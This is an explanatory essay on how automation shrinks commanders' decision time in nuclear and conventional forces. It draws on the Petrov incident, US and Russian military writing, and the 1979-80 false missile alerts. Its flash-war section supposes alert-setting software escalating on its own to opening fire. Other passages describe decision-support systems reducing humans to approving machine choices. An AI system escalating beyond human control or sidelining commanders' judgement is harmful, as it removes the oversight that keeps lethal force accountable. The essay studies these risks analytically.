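# Decision time and the crisis of command in automated nuclear and conventional forces

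## What decision time and command authority mean

Armed forces automate parts of command largely to save time. Sensors detect threats sooner, software sorts reports faster than a staff can, and some weapons can fire without waiting for an order. This does not necessarily give commanders longer to think. Decision time is the time a commander has to decide after detection, assessment and consultation, before it is too late for an order to take effect. Command authority is the recognised right to order the use of force, and the responsibility for the result. In a crisis of command, the people who hold that authority lack the time, the information or the practical power to exercise it.

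In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a siren howled and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and four more launches then appeared. Petrov's instructions were to go by the computer readouts and report any strike to his superiors. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that every second he took left the leadership less time. A separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but the protocol treated them only as a support service. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he was not certain he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

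Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. But if he had passed the alert on, the people with that authority would have received his report that an attack was under way, with part of their decision time already gone.

### The formula

A military decision has six steps. Sensors detect something. People and software assess what it is and whether it is real. The commander consults advisers, superiors or allies, and then chooses. Someone transmits the order, and the forces execute it. The choice gets whatever time the other steps leave over:

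decision time = time until the attack lands or the opportunity passes − (detection + assessment + consultation + transmission + execution)

In an invented example, a missile fired at an air base takes 20 minutes to arrive. Sensors take 2 minutes to detect it, and the staff need 6 to assess its track and 3 to consult headquarters. Once the commander gives the order to launch aircraft, it takes 1 minute to reach the squadron, and the aircraft take 4 to get off the ground. These steps take 16 minutes in total, which leaves the commander 4 minutes to decide whether to send the aircraft up.

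| Illustrative case (minutes) | Missile flight | Assessment | All other steps | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new software | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Faster assessment | 20 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Faster assessment, faster enemy missile | 14 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Faster assessment, plus 5 minutes checking the software | 20 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

Software that cuts assessment from 6 minutes to 2 doubles the decision time from 4 minutes to 8. If the enemy then fields a missile that arrives in 14 minutes, the commander has 2 minutes to decide, half the original time. Cimbala and Lowther, in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, call this loss "attack time compression". They attribute it to faster weapons and to cyber-attacks that may disable warning systems, and they expect it to raise the risk of both missing a real attack and detecting one that isn't there.

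The checking in the last row is easy to forget. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind the advice and to weigh the advice against the views of the people in the room. This single workshop shows a plausible reaction to such an assistant, but it did not measure the delay. Still, on the invented numbers, five minutes of such questions would leave the commander worse off than having no software.

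The commander can also use the saved minutes to give the order sooner. Before the software arrived, the commander thought for 4 minutes and gave the order at minute 15. With faster assessment, the commander can start thinking at minute 7, think for the same 4 minutes and give the order at minute 11. The aircraft leave earlier, which may be valuable, but the commander has no more time to decide. Some official thinking also emphasizes speed. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", neither of which necessarily gives commanders more time to think.

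The formula is a simplification, since a real staff will consult before assessment is finished. The deadline also depends partly on policy. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warheads land. A government that plans to do this has to decide within the flight time of the enemy's missiles, a limit it could avoid by preparing to absorb the strike and retaliate later. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, notes that the United States and Russia both keep forces they could launch before an attack lands.

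Leaders can also convince themselves that they face a deadline. Cimbala and Lowther give the example of July 1914, when leaders in Berlin, St Petersburg and Vienna believed that only prompt mobilisation and attack could save them from decisive losses. They therefore advise taking time pressure off commanders, so that nobody escalates merely because they wrongly think "time is up". Western and Russian theories of crisis decisions cover how people choose under that pressure.

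### Gathering, recommending and acting

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standards, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Its effect on command depends heavily on which function is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), whose model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, distinguished four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. If the first two are combined, a machine can take over three functions from a command: gathering information, recommending, and acting.

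A warning network that combines sensor readings and labels them an attack gathers information. It shortens detection and assessment, and formally leaves the choice to the commander. But it also determines much of what the commander sees, so its designers have some influence over the choice before the commander makes it.

A decision-support system is software that sorts information, makes predictions or recommends options, while a person formally decides. When it recommends, it influences the choice by giving the commander one option or a short list. Software that acts can cut the time needed to transmit and execute an order to almost nothing, and it can remove the human choice.

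A single software product may combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when and what to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such software and places the lethal decision there, whichever drone or missile is used. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) predicts that, with systems that only inform, the line between a machine's analysis and a person's judgement will blur. If so, a label such as "decision support" is weak evidence about who decided.

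Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and that it can impose new coordination demands, which also take time.

### What happens when the time runs out

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval to act, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when decision time runs out before the operator answers, because the in-the-loop system then holds fire and the on-the-loop system shoots.

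The same hardware can work either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone as able to run a whole mission while an "operator on the loop" supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. Changing the procedure alone would move the Altius from one category to the other.

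US doctrine anticipates such a move. Bloomberg quotes the revised targeting document as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. A Pentagon official, asked about it, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the document is about future systems and the official was describing current practice.

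Neither term measures how good the human's contribution is. An operator who approves every proposal within seconds is still formally in the loop, but may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments have measured this bias directly. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that keeping a person in the loop may not stop an AI system from "effectively running the show". One of their experts compared having such a system at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

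Official policy tries to address this gap with a standard of judgement. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. Those circumstances include the time available to engage, so the standard sets no minimum decision time. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive.

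### The right to decide and the ability to do it

Formal rules usually make clear who holds command authority. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the American president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch. The revised targeting doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever automated tool they use.

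None of this gives a commander the practical ability to decide. The memorandum has a separate word, "controllability", for something closer to that: the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A commander can hold the full legal right and still lack the ability, in three ways:

1. Too little time. The other steps have used up the minutes, or have left so few that the commander can only say yes or no by reflex.
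2. Too little understanding. The minutes exist, but the commander does not know what is happening outside, or why the machine has produced this warning or this target.
3. No real alternative to the machine's proposal. The commander has time and grasps the situation, but has no other source to check against, no other option ready, or no practical way to refuse.

Decision time and command authority together provide a test for any case of automated command, which is to ask how long the person had, what they understood, and what else they could have done.

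More time helps little if a commander cannot interpret the screen, and software explanations that might help use up some of that time. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* makes this point against the military habit of equating speed with good command. The OODA loop is the American strategist John Boyd's model of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Popular versions treat it as a race, but Boyd's fuller version puts most emphasis on orientation, in which commanders use their experience, culture and incoming information to make sense of what the sensors report. The article's argument is conceptual and it tests no system, but it explains how a commander could complete the loop faster and still not understand the situation.

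Petrov's situation seems to meet this test only in part. He had a little time, though nobody had told him how much. He could not see why the computer assigned the alert such high confidence, and that made him suspicious, because the alert had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He did have an alternative, since other operators saw nothing and he was willing to report a fault. He said his colleagues, all career soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

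### Always and never

Nuclear forces make all of this harder because they must meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always launch when the proper authority orders it, and they must never launch otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that the US military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

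The dilemma affects all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the formula, safeguards on the "never" side tend to use up time. Requiring a second official to agree lengthens consultation, and storing warheads apart from their missiles lengthens execution. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, adds that such measures leave an arsenal more exposed to a strike that destroys the weapons or kills the leaders before they can respond.

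Delegation, the transfer of all or part of a decision to a subordinate or a machine, is the usual way to recover lost decision time. Predelegation is authority given in advance to use weapons under stated conditions without a further order. It saves the time needed for calls up and down the chain of command, but the leader must decide earlier, before anyone knows the facts of the crisis that the decision will govern. Arceneaux objects that fewer layers of authorisation also make unwanted use more likely.

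Crews far down the chain of command must fire the weapons, so every nuclear state gives them the ability to do so at some point. Arceneaux classifies states by when this happens. Under delegative control, crews have the ability even in peacetime, whether or not they have the authority. Under conditional control, leaders withhold it in peacetime and give it to crews early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders withhold it until late in a crisis, often using permissive action links, technical locks that let crews possess a weapon without being able to use it. He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one.

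Arceneaux finds conditional control dangerous, although it looks like a sensible compromise. The handover of authority comes just as uncertainty sets in, and an adversary may read the preparations as a sign of attack. His evidence on Russia comes from doctrine, authorisation procedures and warhead storage, so what Moscow would do in a severe crisis remains an inference. He judges assertive control the safest in a crisis, but a state that adopts it risks being unable to retaliate after an enemy's first strike.

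## Western and Russian research on short decision time and crises of command

Western and Russian writers largely agree that modern weapons leave commanders less time to decide, but they disagree about whether automation eases or worsens the shortage. Some of the sharpest disagreement is among Russians. Officers who write in Russian military journals mostly see artificial intelligence as the remedy, but a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's academy has warned since 2018 that it could leave people with little to do except approve machines' decisions. Several Western scholars share his concern.

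### Authority without time

Lawyers and ethicists have mostly worried about autonomous weapons, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that decision-support systems raise equally urgent problems. These systems formally leave the decision to a person, but in an operation, time pressure, the limits of human cognition and the opacity of the software can combine to reduce that person to a marginal role. Debates on autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", meaning that a person must have real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. The paper proposes extending that demand to software that only advises.

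These pressures make one another worse, and opaque software does the most damage when time is shortest. A commander with an hour can call the analysts and ask why the software put a building on the target list. With only two minutes, the commander has no time to ask and would struggle to justify afterwards a decision to ignore a system that has usually been right.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* argues that AI cannot reliably replace people, or even complement them, in understanding a strategic situation well enough to make judgements about it. On this view, the more armed forces depend on AI, the more they need human involvement. Combined with the argument that decision time is shrinking, this implies that human judgement matters more just as people have less time to use it. Neither argument shows how often this happens.

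### The strategic zeitnot

In *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"), the slides for an April 2026 lecture, Vadim Kozyulin names three threats from military AI: the loss of meaningful human control, damage to strategic stability (the condition in which neither of two powers has an incentive to strike first), and "the outsourcing of C4ISR and strategic *zeitnot*". C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which covers most of what a headquarters does before it gives an order. *Zeitnot* is a chess term, borrowed from German, for having too many moves to make in the time left, when a player can lose a sound position by hurrying.

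Kozyulin explained the reasoning behind the phrase more fully in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council in autumn 2018, which listed the same three groups of threats as the slides. He wrote that people take too long, compared with machines, to assess a situation and reach the right decision. In his account, leading states were therefore developing programmes in which supercomputers would analyse the data and prepare scenarios for political and military leaders. He expected time pressure to push governments to hand over the assessment of national threats and the use of weapons too, leaving people with "just one button to press to approve decisions made by machines".

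In this argument, lack of time is both a cause and a result of outsourcing. A government automates because its leaders are short of time. Its forces then act faster, which leaves rival leaders short of time, so the rivals automate too. Facing faster opponents, the first government has a new reason to automate further. This cycle connects Kozyulin's claim that time pressure leads to automation with his warning that automation leaves too little time for meaningful decisions, though he does not set it out in these steps.

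Most of Kozyulin's evidence is a list of programmes. In the Pentagon's COMPASS project, software would infer an opponent's intentions in a "grey zone" conflict short of war, suggest probing actions to the operator and track the opponent's reactions. Diamond Shield, a Lockheed Martin system, would gather data from land, sea, air and space and distribute it to commanders at every level. Kozyulin also describes a "military internet of things" in which a soldier is one element of a network that takes some decisions without people, and takes more of them as its algorithms improve. By 2026 he had added agentic AI, systems that can set goals and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human control, which the Pentagon plans to test in battle management. These programmes are good evidence that armed forces want to hand over these functions, but much weaker evidence that any commander has lost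 time as a result, since a programme's aims do not show how a headquarters will use it.

One of Kozyulin's slides describes stock-exchange trading robots, which can either signal trades for an operator to decide on or trade entirely by themselves. He puts the average time between placing an order and confirming it at 3 milliseconds. At that speed, a program could complete 80,000 consecutive orders in the four minutes that the air base commander had in the earlier example. Kozyulin does not state a conclusion, but his point is likely that competition makes the two modes hard to keep apart, because an operator who must approve each trade will always act after the rival programs have finished.

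His list of risks changed a little between the two texts. In 2018 he named too little time for meaningful decisions, insufficient human control, strategic decisions that follow algorithms instead of human logic, and a lack of understanding between person and machine. The 2026 list, for what he calls the "human-machine tandem", drops the item about algorithms and adds the replacement of people by machines and an "asymmetric" response from the enemy. He does not explain the last item, but *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, a 2024 report from the Diplomatic Academy, describes one version of it, in which countries that fall behind in technology will have to rely on nuclear, anti-satellite, cyber and possibly biological weapons. If so, an army that becomes faster than its opponent could give that opponent more reason to use such weapons early.

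Kozyulin and Sidorova (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Power Potential*, apply the argument to nuclear forces. They report serious concern among experts that connecting AI to nuclear command and communications would greatly shorten the time for assessing a situation, speed up the response to a possible threat and make the consequences of a mistake much worse. They also list faster decisions among the military benefits of AI. The two statements are consistent if speed is useful when a mistake would lose one drone but dangerous when it could destroy a city.

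Kozyulin thinks it is impossible to prohibit autonomous weapons or stop their development, and he does not call for a ban. He would let each state choose its own form of human control, which may be indirect. He also wants operators to keep the ability to stop a system in an emergency. But an emergency stop only works if the operator has time to notice a problem and decide to use it, and the strategic zeitnot he describes takes away that time.

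He also acknowledged an opposite trend in 2018. Satellites, social networks and electronic surveillance have made the world more transparent, with a huge number of sensors that report threats "before they even materialize", which gives commanders more time. A government that sees an army assembling weeks before it moves is under less pressure than one that first sees missiles in flight. Whether technology shortens decision time overall therefore depends on whether sensors or weapons improve faster.

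### The comparison with 1914

Another page of the slides, titled "Mechanism of the slide towards WWI", lists railways, mobilisation plans, the telegraph and universal conscription as the innovations that inspired European general staffs at the end of the nineteenth century. An earlier table pairs the same four with Germany's Schlieffen Plan for a short war in which the army would encircle the enemy with a crushing blow to the flanks. Kozyulin does not explain how these innovations led to war, but an invented example shows one way that faster mobilisation could shorten decision time.

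Two neighbouring states each need 20 days to assemble an army. One starts mobilising, and the other spends 5 days on diplomacy before doing the same. When the first army is complete, the second is three-quarters assembled, which may be enough to defend the frontier. Both states then build railways that cut mobilisation to 10 days, so the same 5 days of diplomacy leave the second state with only half its army when the first is ready. Both governments have the same legal authority as before, but each day of delay now leaves a state twice as far behind.

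This fits Cimbala and Lowther's account of July 1914, in which leaders believed waiting was too dangerous. The example also shows how a technology that speeds up one state's forces can leave every state, including that one, with less time to decide.

One war is not enough to show that the technology was the cause. European states had railways and telegraphs for decades before 1914, and during that time several crises passed without a general war. A mobilisation plan is a policy, and a government could have written one that allowed for a pause, although Kozyulin heads part of his history "technological predetermination". His table also shows how badly planners could misjudge what their technology would do. The row after the Schlieffen Plan covers 1914 and 1915, when artillery, machine guns and fortifications produced a war of attrition.

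July 1914 is a reasonable precedent for the half of his argument about strategic zeitnot, in which leaders believe they are about to run out of time. It offers little evidence about the other half, outsourcing command to software, because the leaders of 1914 read the telegrams, argued with their generals and signed the orders without recommendations from any machine.

### The Russian military case for automated control

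Russian officers, by contrast, have long worked in the hope that machines can give commanders more control over events. Their automated control systems, or ASUs in the Russian abbreviation, are computer systems that help a headquarters plan and manage its forces. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) draws on Russian military journals from 2014 to October 2024, as well as official documents and news reports. It describes the most developed ASUs as expert systems, which follow predefined rules and do not learn. Russian authors expect AI to remove that limit. Some claim that it can decide with incomplete information in a changing situation, and that it can make command and fire faster and more precise. A "unified information space" for the armed forces would give commanders more reliable information in real time.

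*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it operates in favourable institutional circumstances, which may be missing in war. Critics have recognised since the Cold War that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. Russian authors expect AI to help most when information is incomplete and conditions change suddenly, but by the paper's argument, AI is likely to do badly in those situations.

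Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two co-authors set out the military reasoning in a 2022 article for the journal *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"). An English translation appears in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), from an American research organisation. The argument goes as follows:

1. Weapons are more effective and the situation changes faster, so a commander's mistakes cost more. In some cases there will be no time or resources to correct them.
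2. Commanders therefore need intelligence that anticipates events.
3. To cut the delay between receiving information and using it, networks should join reconnaissance and strike weapons into single systems.
4. Systems based on AI will keep decisions accurate at this pace.

Kozyulin could have written the first step of the argument by Sergeantov and his co-authors. He and the officers both start from the shortage of time but disagree about the remedy. The officers call AI-based command "the reality of tomorrow" and support this with a remark that Russian scientists have taken the first steps toward it. Their article is a forecast, and they neither test nor model its fourth step.

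It also contains an objection to its own proposal. It observes that more complex command systems have more vulnerable elements, and recommends that Russia exploit this. In its account of future war, an attacker wins information superiority before the fighting starts and aims to paralyze the enemy's command at lightning speed, which amounts to deliberately causing a crisis of command. Strikes and other pressure fall first on the political leadership and only at the end on the armed forces. But a Russian commander who relied on a single network of sensors, software and weapons would offer the enemy the same kind of target. If the network failed mid-battle, the staff would have to return to slower methods while the fighting continued at the pace the network had set.

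The civilian systems analysts Masloboev and Tsygichko (2025) make a similar case in *Анализ тенденций влияния искусственного интеллекта на геополитику и безопасность* ("Trends in the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Geopolitics and Security"). They write that AI multiplies the speed of processing information and making decisions, which allows new methods of controlling troops at every level. The paper combines a review of open literature with expert judgement. It also warns that autonomous systems could cause unpredictable escalation if they fail or if someone deliberately disrupts them.

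Several figures circulate in support of the military case:

| Claim | Who reports it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a target takes 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes | Diplomatic Academy | Pentagon officials, on artillery linked to satellites and AI |
| An infantry platoon with AI has ten times the combat power | Diplomatic Academy | US Army war games in 2019 |
| AI might make weapons 5 to 15 times more effective | Puranen and Kukkola | Russian military authors |

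None of these three figures measures decision time, and two come from the United States. The artillery figure is the most relevant, though the officials make it conditional on reliable communications. They claim that the time taken to destroy a target falls from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, so all the time saved goes into firing earlier and none into thinking. The forces under attack have nearly 20 minutes less to move or find out what is happening, and the Russian battery would lose the same time if the enemy bought the same system.

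A tenfold gain in a war game is also hard for a commander to interpret. It describes how much a platoon could achieve, but a platoon can fight much better while its headquarters understands less of what the platoon is doing. Puranen and Kukkola do not explain how the Russian authors arrived at the range of 5 to 15.

Kozyulin and Sidorova publish a model and show its steps. They score a state's military power by adding nine components, among them the armed forces, military spending, population, territory and GDP, for a maximum of 100. They scale each component to the world leader's value. For instance, American military spending of $877 billion earns the full 25 points, and South Korea's $46.4 billion earns 1.32. South Korea scores 32 in total and North Korea 20.5. They then double North Korea's score to 41 for its nuclear weapons, following a formula that Clifford German proposed in 1960.

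The model rests on the assumption that AI matters about as much to military power in this century as nuclear weapons do. It includes a separate index of AI development, based on indicators such as private investment, cyber security and the use of industrial robots. South Korea scores 0.484 out of a maximum of 1. North Korea has no usable data, so it is assigned half of South Korea's score. The model can rank states if the reader accepts its assumptions, but it cannot show that AI strengthens a commander, because no component measures how much time a commander has or how well a headquarters works.

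### Automated command in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test than forecasts and indices. The Diplomatic Academy report, drawing on recent wars in general, claims that merging intelligence with communications and command networks made units several times more effective, and that digital technology made even old equipment faster and more accurate. It does not explain how it arrived at "several times". It also observes that new military solutions often come from enthusiasts in the field who use commercial parts and whatever else is at hand, which is quite different from the unified system that the military theorists describe.

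Two Russian army officers, Lieutenant General G. V. Yeryomin and Colonel S. N. Chorny, gave a less flattering account in the next issue of *Voennaya Mysl*, also in the CNA collection. Drawing on experience with small drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and in the first months of the invasion of Ukraine, they concluded that existing measures against drones were ineffective. Russian reconnaissance did not detect small drones reliably or in time. Radars performed poorly against small, slow, low-flying targets, and the methods for collecting, processing and distributing information about the air situation were imperfect.

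The first step had failed, which reduced the time available for a decision. If a radar picks up a drone one minute before it arrives, even a headquarters that assesses the signal instantly has less than a minute to act. Better software would improve the distribution of information, but it could not recover the minutes lost before anyone saw the drone. The two officers recommend better radars and more integration, with reconnaissance equipment fully compatible with the automated equipment at command posts. They treat the failure as a reason to complete the automated system, although the same evidence could make a planner cautious about depending on it.

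Russia's top command has plenty of computing power. According to Kozyulin, the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow has 236 petabytes of storage, compared with 12 at its Pentagon counterpart, and is linked to 73 federal bodies and 1,320 state corporations and defence enterprises. These figures measure capacity, not whether a warning from a trench reaches an air defence crew in time.

According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian military writers before 2022 increasingly expected information superiority to decide wars, perhaps with little direct contact between armies. The invasion of Ukraine turned attention back, at least for a time, to winning large conventional wars, and one Russian author has called it a "watershed war" that contradicts earlier assumptions. Many Russian military scholars nevertheless think the war demonstrates the value of AI in drones, air defence, electronic warfare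 and command. Puranen and Kukkola caution that debates in the journals do not fully match how the Russian armed forces prepare for war, so the scholars' enthusiasm for AI is weak evidence of what commanders have in their command posts.

The drone article is evidence against the claim that automation had already given Russian commanders firm control by 2022. It also gives little support to Kozyulin's warning. The officers complain that their systems collect too little information and share it badly, whereas Kozyulin fears systems so fast that people can only agree with them. Bad automation can cause a crisis of command long before an army has automation good enough to cause the crisis he predicts.

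### Flash wars and circuit breakers

In a flash crash, prices collapse within minutes as trading programs react to one another. The "flash war" argument is that opposing military algorithms could escalate a conflict in the same way. In an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the speaker describes a possible tipping point at which combat moves too fast for people to respond and they have to leave the decision loop altogether. The speaker asks how anyone would then control escalation or end a war happening at superhuman speed, and says there are no good answers yet.

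In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, let software set the alert level of their forces, from 1 (peace) to 5 (opening fire). Each program is designed to go one level above the other side and takes 10 seconds to react. A's program misreads an exercise and moves to level 2. B's program then goes to 3, A's to 4, and B's to 5, so B opens fire 30 seconds after the original mistake. Neither program malfunctioned after the misreading, and each followed a rule that its designers might have defended as prudent.

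The example depends on both governments having let their software raise the alert and fire. Banks and funds give trading programs similar permission to buy and sell. If an army's software can only recommend actions, the chain stops at the first person who declines to act. The danger of a flash war therefore depends at least as much on how much governments delegate as on how fast their algorithms run. Kozyulin worries that competition will weaken the protection human approval provides, either because governments will delegate more or because the person approving each step will no longer have time to refuse.

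Exchanges can control fast trading programs because they have authority over everyone who trades on them. They use circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far too quickly, and can sometimes cancel trades afterwards. A common suggestion is that armies could build similar delays into their systems, but states at war have no authority above them that could stop all sides at once, and nobody can undo a missile strike. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* emphasises this kind of institutional difference when it contrasts commerce with the "anarchic realm of war".

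A delay can still help when only one side adopts it, because it slows the whole exchange. Suppose A's program must wait 10 minutes before it matches any rise by B. A misreads the exercise and goes to level 2, and B goes to level 3 after 10 seconds. B's program then stops because A has done nothing new for it to react to. People in both capitals now have 10 minutes to discover the mistake and telephone each other.

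If B's rise to level 3 was the start of a real attack, A has lost 10 minutes and may lose aircraft or launchers that it could have saved. The timer therefore poses the same always/never dilemma as a lock. The harm from waiting depends on the action. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is useless after a 10-minute pause, but delaying an order to retaliate from a submarine that the enemy cannot find does very little harm. Delays are therefore most practical for decisions that could widen a war, provided that the forces needed to carry them out can survive the wait.

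## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1995, and launch on warning

Missiles in fixed silos may be destroyed before they can be launched, because the enemy knows where they are and one accurate warhead can probably destroy a silo. Launch on warning means firing the missiles before the enemy warheads arrive, but the president must then rely on sensors and computers that have repeatedly given false warnings of attack.

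### The minutes of a missile attack

In 1980 US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms in the American warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Ground radars would then track the missiles, picking up any from submarines first and those from the Soviet Union several minutes later. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine's missile could take less, though the unclassified report gives no figure.

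Four command posts shared the results. The most important were NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses missile warnings; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; and the Pentagon's command centre. Their officers could call three kinds of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers examined ambiguous data. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference, which nobody had ever called, would bring in the president.

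*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research group, puts the warning time from satellites at 25 to 30 minutes and from the northern radars at about 15. An older system gave 3 to 7 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast. The collection also quotes Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defence secretary, as saying that the president had 3 to 7 minutes to order retaliation.

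Conferring about a warning also takes time. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise produced a missile track whose possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told his superior at the White House that he had joined the call within a minute. The call ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

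The National Security Archive (2019) published conflicting estimates of how long the steps after the president's decision would take. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, calculated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. A study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes just to send and carry out the order, including 11 for the launch crews. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, replied that the launch took three minutes at most.

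Russian figures are scarcer. *High Degree Of Alert Of Nuclear Arms And Accident As A Factor* (Arbatov, Belous and colleagues, 2001) cites simulations in which Russia's leaders had 3 to 4 minutes to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' undated *Strategic Command and Control* describes a command system able to obtain authority to use nuclear weapons within 10 minutes.

| Step | Minutes | Source of the figure |
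|---|---|---|
| Flight of a Soviet land-based missile to the US | about 30 | Official: Senate inquiry |
| US satellite warning | 25 to 30 | Historians, partly from a declassified study |
| US warning from northern radars | about 15 | Official planning papers |
| US warning of a submarine missile | 3 to 7 | Historians, partly from a declassified study |
| US threat assessment conference | 5 | Official: Odom's memo, one case |
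| US president's choice | 3 to 7 | Gates's memoir |
| US decision to missiles at high altitude | about 7 | RAND estimate |
| Russian leaders' choice | 3 to 4 | Arbatov and colleagues, from simulations |
| Russian authority to use nuclear weapons | up to 10 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Readying a Russian silo missile | about 1 | Arbatov and colleagues |

If the satellites give 25 minutes' warning and the missiles need 7 minutes to get clear, 18 minutes remain for assessment, conferences and the president's choice. In the early 1970s, an officer gave a government advisory committee a similar figure of about 20 minutes. If the only warning is the 15 minutes from radar, 8 minutes remain. A submarine missile allows at most 7 minutes' warning, which leaves no time for a decision.

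A 1981 Pentagon report came to much the same conclusion about submarines. In one of its scenarios, attacks on the command network began 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. The report concluded that no combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet submarine missiles of the mid-1970s were not accurate enough to threaten silos, so the more immediate danger then was to command posts and to bombers on the ground.

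Russian leaders may lose time waiting for radar data. The retired Russian general Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, explains that Russia's satellites could report where missiles had taken off and roughly how many, but not where they were heading. Radars along the border supply the heading, and the leadership decides only after it has their data. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, says the satellites detect missiles about one minute before the radars do. That is hard to accept for missiles fired from the United States, because the American figures imply a gap of 10 to 15 minutes. If the American gap applies, Russia's leaders wait for about half of the missile's flight before they can start deciding.

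### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, data from a software test got into NORAD's live warning display, and screens there showed a simulated mass Soviet attack as if it were real. A National Security Archive posting gives the number as 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president.

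Officers could check the display against the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says this took six minutes. The accounts conflict over what NORAD believed in the meantime. Its officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. According to the further posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack "was underway". NORAD had a reason to sound calm when it briefed a senator, so I conclude only that it recognised the error within minutes and may at first have believed the attack was real.

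Only the president could have ordered a launch, and nobody appears to have told him about the warning. According to Gates, William Odom woke the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was within a minute of telling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

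Gates dates the 3 a.m. call to November 1979, but he may have the wrong alarm, since Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits the time of the call. It also came from a fault that inserted the digit 2 into messages, so the figure of 2,200 missiles seems to fit June better than November, when the false count was 1,400. Gates's first figure, 250, fits neither alarm.

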